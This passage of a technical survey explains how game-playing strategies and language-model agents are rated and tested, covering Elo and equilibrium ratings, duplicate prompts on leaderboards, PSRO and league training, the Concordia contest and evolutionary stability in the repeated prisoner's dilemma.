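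Voting counts a narrow win as much as a large one. It also counts duplicate tasks as extra votes. Lanctot and colleagues consider this useful because an evaluator can repeat important tasks to give them more weight, but it is a problem if anyone can submit tasks.

### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended full protection against copies to general-sum games with any number of players. It uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium* instead of a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies, one for each player. If a coordinator draws a combination from this distribution, which the players know, no player can expect to gain by always using one particular strategy while the others follow the draw.

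The ratings come from repeating a simple calculation:

1. For each strategy, work out how much a player would gain on average by always using it instead of following the draw.
2. Choose the distribution that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
3. Some strategies cannot go below this level. Record it as their rating and hold it fixed.
4. Repeat the process for the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

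The ratings are never above zero, because nobody can gain by deviating from an equilibrium. A player who switched to a strategy rated −1 would lose 1 point on average. Several distributions may satisfy these conditions, but they all give the same ratings. A copy of a strategy has the same gain as the original, and adding it doesn't change the ratings. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match those from Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

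In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect. Defection gets a rating of 0, and cooperation gets −1, because a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0 instead of 1. Defection is rated higher even though both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

Marris and colleagues also used ratings to select strategies in a simulation. They began with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly discarded the worst-rated quarter and added new random ones. In a general-sum game, selecting by deviation rating brought the strategies closer to equilibrium, while selecting by average payoff did not. But average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods. A deviation rating therefore measures how well a strategy holds up among the alternatives, not how much the players earn. The CoopEval benchmark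 has used deviation ratings to evaluate language models in social dilemmas.

### Duplicate prompts

Sites such as Chatbot Arena give language models Elo-type ratings based on users' votes for the better of two replies to prompts they submit. Copies of prompts are the copies that matter most in these ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added duplicates of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 duplicates, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the researchers' equilibrium rating even after 500.

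Their method adds a third player to the meta-game. Two players choose models, and the third chooses a prompt and earns more when the two replies differ in quality. The equilibrium therefore gives weight to prompts that separate strong models. The method chooses among equilibria using a measure of evenness that counts duplicates only once. This fully protects the ratings from exact duplicates, but protects them less from prompts that are merely similar.

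Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. Such a preference doesn't explain why the duplicates lowered its ranking under one rating method and not the other. The three top models did best against models from their own families. This suggests that a developer could, intentionally or not, raise a leading model's Elo rating by entering more of its smaller models.

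Liu and colleagues then simulated a series of developers, each releasing whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models specialized in the skill that the prompts happened to test most when they were rated by Elo, but improved across several skills when they were given the equilibrium rating. Real developers have goals besides leaderboard positions, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

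### A moving pool

If every agent in a pool improves by the same amount, win rates and ratings stay the same, so a constant rating can hide progress. It can also hide a decline if the agent's rivals get worse too or weaker ones replace them. A frozen agent may lose rating points only because its opponents have learned to beat it.

OpenAI's o3 has three ratings that come from different scales and mostly reflect who else was playing, so its lower ratings and ranks over time don't show that it became a worse player. In August 2025, Chessdom reported that o3 had come first in Game Arena's opening chess event, with an estimated human rating of 1686. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' later chess results, it came third with 1009, on a scale where the weakest model has 0. By November 2026, it was 25th of 39 models, with 164.5 points on a new scale covering ten games.

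One solution is to rate models against an opponent that doesn't change. *LLM CHESS* (2025) uses the chess engine Dragon 1, whose skill levels each have an estimated human rating. A higher rating against the same engine indicates better play. However, few games have such an engine, and playing against an engine that never adapts doesn't test how well a model would cope with opponents that do.

### Game leaderboards in 2026

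In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues originally used Elo for chess and chips won for poker. For Werewolf, in which two hidden werewolves try to outlast six villagers, they used an equilibrium rating that builds on work by Liu and colleagues. Elo is a poor fit for Werewolf because the game has eight players and secret roles, and some roles win more often than others. The equilibrium rating separates a model's results by role. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its team's chances of winning when it played the Seer, a villager with private information.

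Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a newer leaderboard that combines ten games into one Elo-type rating, with equal weight for each game. It covers 39 models and 147,015 matches. In November 2026, the highest and lowest ratings were:

| Model | Rating | Predicted score for Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 59% |
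| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | 78 | 88% |

**New entrants.** A new model starts with a full quota of matches against every current model. Once the software is more than 95% confident which model in a pair is stronger, it starts reducing that pair's quota. The 16 models that joined after the first release needed 63% fewer matches than they would have with full quotas. To keep the scale steady, the researchers hold the average rating of a group of unchanged older models constant. The newcomers had little effect on the order of the 15 unchanged models, none of which moved more than one place relative to the others.

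Six models were retired in October 2026. They remain on the leaderboard but never played some of the newer models, so 293 of the 6,972 combinations of game and model pair are unplayed. The ratings compare the models in these pairs through shared opponents, which works only if strength lies on a single scale.

Scheduling may be a weakness for the same reason. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 96% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. Hamilton and colleagues' result implies that if the models beat each other in cycles, this uneven schedule will affect the ratings. Plomecka and colleagues checked the scheduler against a complete set of real matches only for chess, where it reproduced the ranking almost perfectly. They acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes a single strength for each model.

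This assumption hides differences between models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had overall ratings less than 4 points apart in the first release, but Opus 5 won their contests in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. A developer choosing a model to negotiate contracts would learn more from the bargaining results than from the overall rating.

### Why win-loss ratings suit social dilemmas badly

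Even in a zero-sum game, the player that wins most often may not earn the most. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' poker results, Grok 4 won the third-most chips of the ten models but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Its chips came from large wins against a few opponents.

In a social dilemma, the difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose nine tit-for-tat players and one constant defector all play each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 0.9 chance of another round each time. The defector beats every tit-for-tat player 14 to 9, and the tit-for-tat players draw 30 to 30 with each other. If the higher total counts as a win, the defector wins all nine of its matches and gets the top Elo rating. Because it never loses, no finite rating is high enough to fit its results. Yet it averages 14 points a match, while the tit-for-tat players average nearly 28.

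Ranking by average payoff would put tit-for-tat first in this pool, but that ranking also depends on which players are included. If the defector instead faced nine players who always cooperate, it would average 50 points and the cooperators would average about 27.

Plomecka and colleagues' leaderboard includes a bargaining game in which both models earn something if they agree and nothing if they don't. The combined rating counts each match as a win, a draw or a loss. If the win goes to the model that earns more, a deal worth 9 to one model and 10 to the other counts as a loss for the first, while failing to agree counts as a draw. Training a model to raise its rating could then teach it to reject good deals.

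The leaderboard also has two team games, in which each team consists of copies of one model. These games test whether a model can cooperate with itself, which is easier than cooperating with an unfamiliar partner if the copies share habits.

### Strategies missing from the list

All of these ratings compare strategies on a fixed list. Some versions of rock-paper-scissors add a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Nash averaging rates rock, paper and scissors at 0 before the well is added. Afterwards, the unbeatable mix is one third each of paper, scissors and well, and rock's rating drops to −1/3. Nobody could have predicted the drop from the original results, because they contain no information about the well.

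The same applies to a deployed agent such as KataGo, whose record against ordinary opponents did not show that a much weaker attacker could beat it. Adding that attacker to a large pool would barely lower KataGo's Elo rating, because the attacker would be one opponent among many. An equilibrium rating could fall much further, but only after somebody had found the attacker and added it to the pool.

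## Populations of strategies trained against one another

Researchers can automate the search for strategies missing from a list by training new strategies against those already on it, adding the new ones to the list, and repeating. They developed these methods to produce strong players, but can also use them to measure whether a strategy remains successful as opponents adapt.

### Four training methods

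**Population-based training**, in the strict sense, is a way of tuning a learning algorithm's settings, such as how much each update changes the network. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks in parallel with different settings. Every so often, a poorly performing network copied the weights and settings of a better one, slightly altered the settings and continued training. The networks don't have to play each other. Jaderberg and colleagues used the method for machine translation, which has no opponents, so using population-based training does not by itself show how well an agent copes with opponents that adapt.

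In **self-play against past versions**, the opponents are all copies of the agent. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time. Developers therefore keep an archive of past versions and choose opponents from it. Against an archive of rock and paper, scissors only breaks even, while paper wins half of its games and ties the rest.

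**League training** adds agents whose only job is to find weaknesses. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes who trained against whom:

| Agent | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and every agent in the league | To become the final player |
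| Main exploiter | Current and past main agents | To find the main agent's weaknesses |
| League exploiter | Every agent in the league | To find weaknesses of the league as a whole |

The developers periodically reset the exploiters to an agent that had learned only from human games, which kept the league varied. The league ran for 14 days with 16 specialized processors per agent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the extra types of agent greatly increase the resources required.

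*TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft program, notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agent as training went on. Either the main agent had few weaknesses left, or the exploiters weren't good enough to find them. In TStarBot-X's league, which produced 452 exploiters over 57 days, exploiters that trained continually stayed competitive with the main agent. It is therefore plausible that AlphaStar's exploiters were too weak, although the two main agents may also have differed in strength.

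In **policy-space response oracles** (PSRO), a table of results determines which opponents each new strategy trains against. A "policy" in machine learning is a strategy, and an "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response.

### The PSRO loop

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO as a loop of four steps:

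1. Play the strategies on the list against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the meta-game that the table defines. The solution is a mix of strategies, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new strategy to earn as much as possible against that mix.
4. Add it to the list and return to step 1.

The next table follows the loop in rock-paper-scissors with the well, starting from a list that contains only rock.

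| Strategies on the list | Equilibrium mix | Best response to the mix | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper (or well) | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Well | 1/3 |
| All four | One third each of paper, scissors and well | Nothing does better than break even | 0 |

The loop finds the well without anyone suggesting it. The last column shows the exploitability of each mix, and the zero is conclusive because a computer can check all four moves. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains that researchers have to rely on trained best responses in large games. The loop may then stop even though an improvement exists, because training failed to find it.

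In the second row, the mix is all paper, so scissors trains only against paper, and its training doesn't reward doing well against rock. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives this kind of overfitting as the reason PSRO allows mixes other than the Nash equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues gave every strategy on the list at least a small weight. Weighting all the strategies equally turns PSRO into *fictitious play*, an older method of solving games, while giving all the weight to the newest strategy causes the endless circling again.

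### The starting population

*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) warns that PSRO's theoretical guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outcome can depend entirely on the first strategy on the list. With a 0.9 chance of another round and exact best responses, the loop ends as follows:

| First strategy | Best response | Final strategy | Payoff per match against a copy |
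|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | ALLD | ALLD | 10 |
| ALLC | ALLD | ALLD | 10 |
| TFT | Nothing beats TFT's own 30 | TFT | 30 |

Lanctot and colleagues' version starts from random moves. A random player doesn't react to what the other player does, so the best response is to defect every time, and the loop finds no new strategy after that. A test of exploitability would not distinguish this outcome from the tit-for-tat outcome, since both are equilibria.

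*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) adapts PSRO to general-sum games with any number of players by solving for correlated equilibria. But no mix of random play and ALLD would help here, because neither rewards cooperation. Researchers who want to know whether cooperation can last should therefore start the PSRO loop from several different populations, including some with reciprocating strategies.

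### From training to measurement

A researcher can measure a strategy by freezing it, letting a population of opponents adapt to it, and plotting the strategy's payoff in each generation. Each opponent should try to increase its own payoff, as it would in most real markets.

Suppose a researcher tests ALLC and TFT this way, and all the opponents cooperate in the first generation. Both strategies then earn 30 points a match. An opponent that switches to constant defection earns 50 against ALLC, so defection spreads and ALLC's payoff falls to 0. Constant defection earns only 14 against TFT, so it dies out and TFT's payoff stays at 30. If the opponents all defected in the first generation instead, TFT's payoff would start at 9 and could rise to 30 once some of them tried cooperating.

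An exploiter's final result is a single number, but this curve also shows how many generations a strategy holds out. A flat curve is hard to interpret by itself, since the opponents may simply have stopped improving. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, describe endless cycles in which agents discover, forget and rediscover similar strategies. Playing each generation against all earlier ones reveals such a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, the scores might be:

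| | Against generation 1 (rock) | Against generation 2 (paper) | Against generation 3 (scissors) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 (paper) | 1 | | | 1 |
| Generation 3 (scissors) | −1 | 1 | | 0 |
| Generation 4 (rock) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each generation beats the one before it, but the later ones only break even against their ancestors overall.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) calls improvement against earlier generations *historical progress*. *Global progress* also requires improvement against later generations, or against opponents from separate runs. One test for global progress is the *master tournament*, in which each generation's champion plays the champions of all the others. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) objects that this test counts wins regardless of which opponents a champion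 beats. A champion that beats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that beats 498, even if it loses to the lower-ranked champion. The 2011 paper proposes a *dominance tournament*, which counts a champion as an advance only if it beats every earlier champion that counted. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle above, paper would be the last advance.

Tests against ancestors are less informative if the strategy also trained against them. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) warns that keeping ancestors in training reduces cycling but can shift the emphasis from beating current rivals to beating ancestors. A final test therefore needs *held-out co-players*, opponents that were not available while the strategy was being developed.

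### Specialists and private conventions

Core War is a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise warriors. Those that evolved against a single opponent collectively beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but any one of them beat only about 28%. The collective figure makes the warriors look stronger than they are individually because it counts a success whenever any of them succeeds.

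Each new warrior also evolved against all previous champions. Over many rounds, these warriors did better against human-written warriors held out of training. Separate runs converged on similar behavior, which is some reassurance that the result didn't depend on luck, but it also means that opponents from another run would have been a less varied test than the human-written warriors.

Agents can also adapt too closely to a particular partner. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a small maze, repeated the training with only the random seed changed, and then swapped partners between runs. The table shows the two agents' combined score for ordinary training, in which each agent learns independently, and for a parallel version of PSRO.

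| Map | Training | With original partner | With partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Independent | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Smallest | PSRO | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Largest | Independent | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Largest | PSRO | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

PSRO scored slightly lower with familiar partners but avoided most of the loss with unfamiliar ones. In an apple-gathering game where agents did not need to coordinate, swapping partners made almost no difference. A population can thus settle into a convention that works well among its members but fails with outsiders, and no test within the population will detect this.

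### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Melting Pot, a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, made it standard to test agents with unfamiliar co-players in games where players' interests partly overlap. It separates the *substrate* (the rules and surroundings) from the *background population* (the other players), so a researcher can change one and keep the other. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same idea to language-model agents.

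Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, so the teams competed on the code around the model, such as its memory and prompts. The contest had five substrates:

- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- friends try to agree on a pub
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants play the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.

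The players described their actions in ordinary language, and a "game master" program worked out the results. Teams could practice on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and co-players. In *resident* scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority. In *visitor* scenarios, the agent joined a majority of background players. To test whether the agents would notice, a few populations offered no opportunity to cooperate.

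The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, which Smith and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting.

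The ranking also changed with the co-players. The agent with the highest Elo rating in the full field came last by Elo when the finalists played each other, below even the baseline agent, although three voting rules placed it fourth of six. The agent ranked fourth in the full field won the final under all four methods. Only 24 Elo points had separated these two agents in the full field, which gives the higher-rated one a predicted 53% chance of winning, so the reversal is smaller than the change in rank suggests. Still, an agent's score against one held-out group doesn't establish how it would do against another.

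Current models are far more capable than Gemma 2, so the scores are out of date. Because every agent used the same model, the contest could not measure how well an agent cooperates with one built on a different model.

### Best responses written as code

Language models can also produce the new strategies in a PSRO loop. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025) describes an early system of this kind, which compared its programs only with each other. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, added outside opponents. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and some information about the current mix of opponents, then writes a best response as a Python program.

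After 20 rounds of the loop, the researchers tested the final mix against the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots described earlier. They compared several ways of searching for a best response:

| Search method | Average score per match | Largest loss to one bot |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| One attempt, no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
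| One attempt, opponents described in words | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Up to ten revisions, opponents' code shown | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |

Every row used the same game and loop, so these large differences come from the search method. Evolutionary search produced the smallest worst-case loss, though its margin over the revision method is within the variation between runs. But it won much less from the bots. Hennes and colleagues suggest that weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium mix, so the search is no longer rewarded for beating them. In repeated Leduc poker, however, evolutionary search was the best of the language-model methods on both measures.

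The loop never used the held-out bots, but programmers have been discussing them for more than twenty years. Gemini's best program combines 32 predictors and anticipates how its opponent might be predicting it, much as the competition winners did. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini probably learned about such strategies in training, but argue that it still had to work out a response to a new mix of opponents. That seems fair, but a cleaner test would use unpublished opponents.

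### Telling improvement from luck

A population can improve only if selection favors better strategies, and short tests often fail to identify them. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs for a three-a-side game of capture-the-flag between boats. A program's score over three games per opponent correlated at just 0.11 with its score over 20 to 40 games, so selecting programs on three games would have been close to choosing at random.

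Zhang and colleagues used paired tests to reduce this noise in their auction experiments. With 64 pairs of auctions for each proposed edit, pairing halved the variance of the estimated improvement. The four agents together accepted an average of 0.78 edits per generation, compared with 3.98 under a baseline method without such a test.

The researchers then froze the final populations and searched for a better response to each. The responses they found gained 0.0101 per auction against the populations trained with paired tests and 0.0486 against the baseline populations. A bidder at equilibrium in this auction expects to earn 0.05, so the gain against the baseline populations was almost an entire equilibrium payoff, and the other gain was about a fifth of one. Zhang and colleagues caution that their search was limited and does not measure exact exploitability. They also didn't test their method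 without the acceptance threshold. Rejecting every edit would have prevented drift too, so the benefit may have come more from making fewer changes than from choosing better ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Li and colleagues also changed the evaluator during training. Whenever their system found a new champion, it added that program to the pool of test opponents and gave more weight to the opponent the champion found hardest. They compared this with two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the pool fixed. All three used the same language model to rewrite the programs. The final win rates were:

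| System | Five familiar opponents | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Co-evolving evaluator | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve had the best record against familiar opponents but lost about two thirds of its games against unseen ones. The unseen opponents were handwritten programs that shared some techniques with the familiar ones, so the test was not very demanding. Better evidence comes from a 2026 competition against other teams, where Li and colleagues' program placed third in simulation and first with real boats.

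It is less clear that the changing pool was responsible. In a single run without it, the combined score for wins and margins fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but full runs with the same language model differed from one another by more than that. Removing the longer 20-game tests lowered the score further, to 0.385. Although the systems made the same number of revisions, the extra testing in Li and colleagues' system took a lot more computing, which may explain some of its advantage.

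### Strategies that wait before defecting

The best strategies in a population may not be safe to cooperate with. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes tournaments in which five language models wrote complete strategies in Python. The models revised these strategies against a *hall of fame*, an archive of successful strategies that changed during the tournament. Some of the resulting strategies cooperated robustly and outperformed standard reciprocating ones. Others were deceptive. They disguised their intentions, drew the other player in, and then exploited it.

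A deceptive strategy of this kind looks cooperative in any match that ends before its final phase. Tests against an evolved population should therefore use matches at least as long as those the agent will face in practice and report late-match payoffs separately from the average.

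## Evolutionary stability: whether a strategy resists invasion

Exploiters and leagues show whether somebody can build an opponent that does well against a strategy. A strategy can also disappear because its users gradually switch to something else, even if nobody sets out to beat it. The standard test for this comes from biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price tried in 1973 to explain why fighting animals often hold back. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, recount that the pair compared several fighting strategies and showed that restrained ones, once common, could keep out the rest.

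### The two conditions

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* (an ESS) if no rare alternative can spread once almost everyone uses it. Let E(A, B) be the payoff that A earns against B. Strategy S is an ESS if, for every alternative M (the *mutant*), one of these conditions holds:

1. E(S, S) > E(M, S)
2. E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M)

While mutants are rare, nearly every match is against S, so the first condition compares how well S and M do against S. If they tie, the few matches against mutants determine which strategy does better overall.

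A Nash equilibrium between two copies of S requires only that E(S, S) is at least as large as E(M, S) for every mutant M. Every ESS meets this condition, but a strategy that meets it may not be an ESS if some mutant scores as well against it as it scores against itself.

In the payoff table from the opening section, where matches last ten rounds on average, ALLD earns 10 against itself. A lone TFT player earns 9 against ALLD, and a lone ALLC player earns 0, so ALLD is an ESS among these three strategies. TFT earns 30 against itself and resists invasion by ALLD, which earns 14 against it. But ALLC also earns 30 against TFT, and TFT and ALLC each earn 30 against ALLC, so TFT meets neither ESS condition against ALLC. TFT therefore passes the Nash test but is not an ESS.

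Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that a strategy that beats others must also do well against itself to succeed in evolution, because it meets more copies of itself as it spreads.

### Thresholds in a very large population

The ESS conditions cover only tiny numbers of mutants. The *replicator equation* describes what happens at any mixture of strategies:

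dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than average.

Suppose a share x of the population plays TFT and the rest play ALLD. Their average payoffs are:

- TFT: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- ALLD: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

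TFT earns more than ALLD when its share of the population, x, satisfies 17x > 1, so x must exceed 1/17, or about 6%. At 5%, TFT earns 10.05 and ALLD earns 10.2, so TFT dies out. At 10%, TFT earns 11.1 and ALLD earns 10.4, so TFT takes over. ALLD therefore resists a single TFT agent, but not a developer that switches a tenth of all agents to TFT at once.

In a mixture of TFT and ALLC, everyone earns 30, so the replicator equation leaves the shares unchanged. If a share y plays ALLC, a rare ALLD player earns 50y + 14(1 − y) = 14 + 36y, which exceeds 30 when y is greater than 4/9.

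Passing 4/9 lets ALLD in, but doesn't let it take over. ALLD earns its extra payoff from ALLC players, who then decline faster than TFT players. Let r be the number of ALLC players for each TFT player, and s the number of ALLD players for each TFT player. The replicator equation then gives

s = 16 − 2r + K r^(−1/9)

where K depends on the starting mixture. ALLD takes over only if K is positive. If ALLD starts out rare, this requires r to be above 8, so more than 8/9 of the population must play ALLC. If ALLC starts at 60%, ALLD rises to about 21% and then dies out, leaving 74% of the population playing TFT.

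### Takeover by chance in a finite population

The replicator equation leaves out chance, which matters in small populations. The *Moran process* models a population of fixed size N. At each step, one member copies itself, with members that have higher payoffs more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Without new mutants, one strategy eventually takes over.

If all members of a population of size N earn the same, each is equally likely to be the one whose copies take over, so a single neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favors a mutant if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N and opposes it if the probability is lower.

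Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give the takeover probability, ρ, of a single mutant:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ), where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and i from 1 to k

Here fᵢ is the mutants' fitness when there are i of them, and gᵢ is the other players' fitness. Setting fitness equal to average payoff gives the following results for one TFT player among ALLD players:

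| Population | Chance that TFT takes over | Neutral chance (1/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.1% |

TFT begins at a disadvantage in both populations. With 100 players, it gains the advantage once eight use it, which often happens by chance, but with 1,000 players it needs more than 60. ALLD is an ESS by the original definition, yet in the smaller population a TFT player is four times as likely as a neutral mutant to replace ALLD.

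Nowak and colleagues therefore count a strategy as evolutionarily stable in a finite population of size N only if a single mutant earns less than the other players and has less than a 1/N chance of taking over. ALLD meets only the first requirement in the population of 100. If payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces, selection favors TFT replacing ALLD in any population of four or more with this payoff table. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that, at any finite population size, selection can oppose a mutant's initial spread but favor its eventual takeover.

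Chance also changes the mixture of TFT and ALLC, a process called *neutral drift*. In a population of 100 TFT players, a single ALLC mutant has a 1 in 45 chance of spreading to 45 players, just past the level at which ALLD can invade, and a 1 in 89 chance of spreading to 89, where ALLD would be likely to take over. Any one mutant is unlikely to spread this far, but new ALLC players keep appearing.

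### Why no pure strategy is stable

ALLD's stability depends on which alternatives the table includes. *Suspicious tit-for-tat* defects in the first round and then copies its co-player. Among ALLD players it always defects, so it earns the same as they do and can spread by random drift. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) shows that the spread of suspicious tit-for-tat can let a third strategy invade, one that cooperates twice and then copies its co-player. With the payoffs used here, this third strategy earns 27 against suspicious tit-for-tat and 8.1 against ALLD, so it can invade once just over 10% of the population plays suspicious tit-for-tat.

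The problem affects every *pure* strategy, one that never chooses at random. When a pure strategy plays a copy of itself, the two always produce the same sequence of moves, so they never use most of their rule. A mutant can follow the same sequence but respond differently to moves that never occur. It then ties with the original on both ESS conditions.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved a stronger result by allowing several kinds of mutant at once. When future rounds matter enough, every pure strategy is vulnerable to some combination of mutants. Suppose a TFT population contains a few suspicious tit-for-tat players and a few *tit-for-two-tats* players, who defect only after two defections in a row. TFT and tit-for-two-tats earn 30 against each other and themselves. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, TFT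 earns about 23.7 because the two alternate retaliating, whereas tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. Tit-for-two-tats therefore gains on TFT, though neither mutant would have an advantage alone.

García and van Veelen compare four kinds of stability:

| Kind of stability | Requirement | Strategies that qualify in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No mutant earns more against the strategy than a copy would | Infinitely many |
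| Neutral stability | No rare mutant does better, though it may tie | Infinitely many |
| Robustness against indirect invasion | In addition, no chain of neutral mutants lets in a better one | None |
| ESS | Every rare mutant does worse | None |

García and van Veelen also review simulations that put no limit on how complex strategies can be. Chains of neutral mutants caused more than 80% of the moves away from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They conclude that cleverer strategies cannot end the cycles of cooperation and defection.

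The Nash test that Pal and colleagues applied to language models covers only the weakest of these requirements. GRIM, the strategy they inferred for GPT-4o, passes the test in long matches. But it earns the same payoffs as TFT against ALLC, ALLD and copies of itself, so ALLC can drift into a GRIM population, and ALLD can then invade at the same 4/9 threshold.

### Mixed strategies and mistakes

*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) proves that, in a game with finitely many pure strategies, only a pure strategy can resist several kinds of mutant at once. A mixed strategy, which chooses among pure strategies at random, earns an average of their payoffs, so at least one of them must earn at least as much as the mixture. García and van Veelen add that chains of neutral mutants also undermine finite mixtures of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

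The result changes if players sometimes make the wrong move, because every history then eventually occurs and every part of a strategy's rule affects its payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. ALLD qualifies because cooperating with an ALLD player lowers the payoff by a point, whatever has happened before.

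Tit-for-tat (TFT) doesn't resist invasion when players make mistakes. After a mistake, two TFT players retaliate in turn, and either would do better to forgive. Without mistakes, TFT ties with always cooperating (ALLC), but *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* finds that with them, ALLC can invade TFT easily because it avoids these feuds.

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) recovers from mistakes much faster, but ALLD, which always defects, can invade it here. ALLD earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds against WSLS, for an expected total of 31.1, while WSLS earns 30 against itself. WSLS would resist invasion if the matches were longer and the temptation to defect were slightly smaller.

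### How long a strategy prevails

Since strategies replace one another, researchers also measure the share of time each one prevails. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, a finite population moves from always defect (ALLD) to tit-for-tat (TFT) to always cooperate (ALLC) and back to ALLD. The population can spend nearly all of its time at TFT, even though only ALLD is strictly the best response to itself. The most common strategy over time may therefore be one that fails the ESS test.

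Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, studied how this depends on population size and *mutation*, the chance that a player adopts a random new strategy at each update. Cooperating cost a player nearly as much as it gave the co-player, which makes cooperation hard to sustain. The table shows what happened in populations of 1,000 when payoffs strongly affected which strategies spread:

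| Chance of mutation per update | State of the population |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | More often defecting than cooperating |
| 0.5% to 5% | Cooperating nearly all the time |
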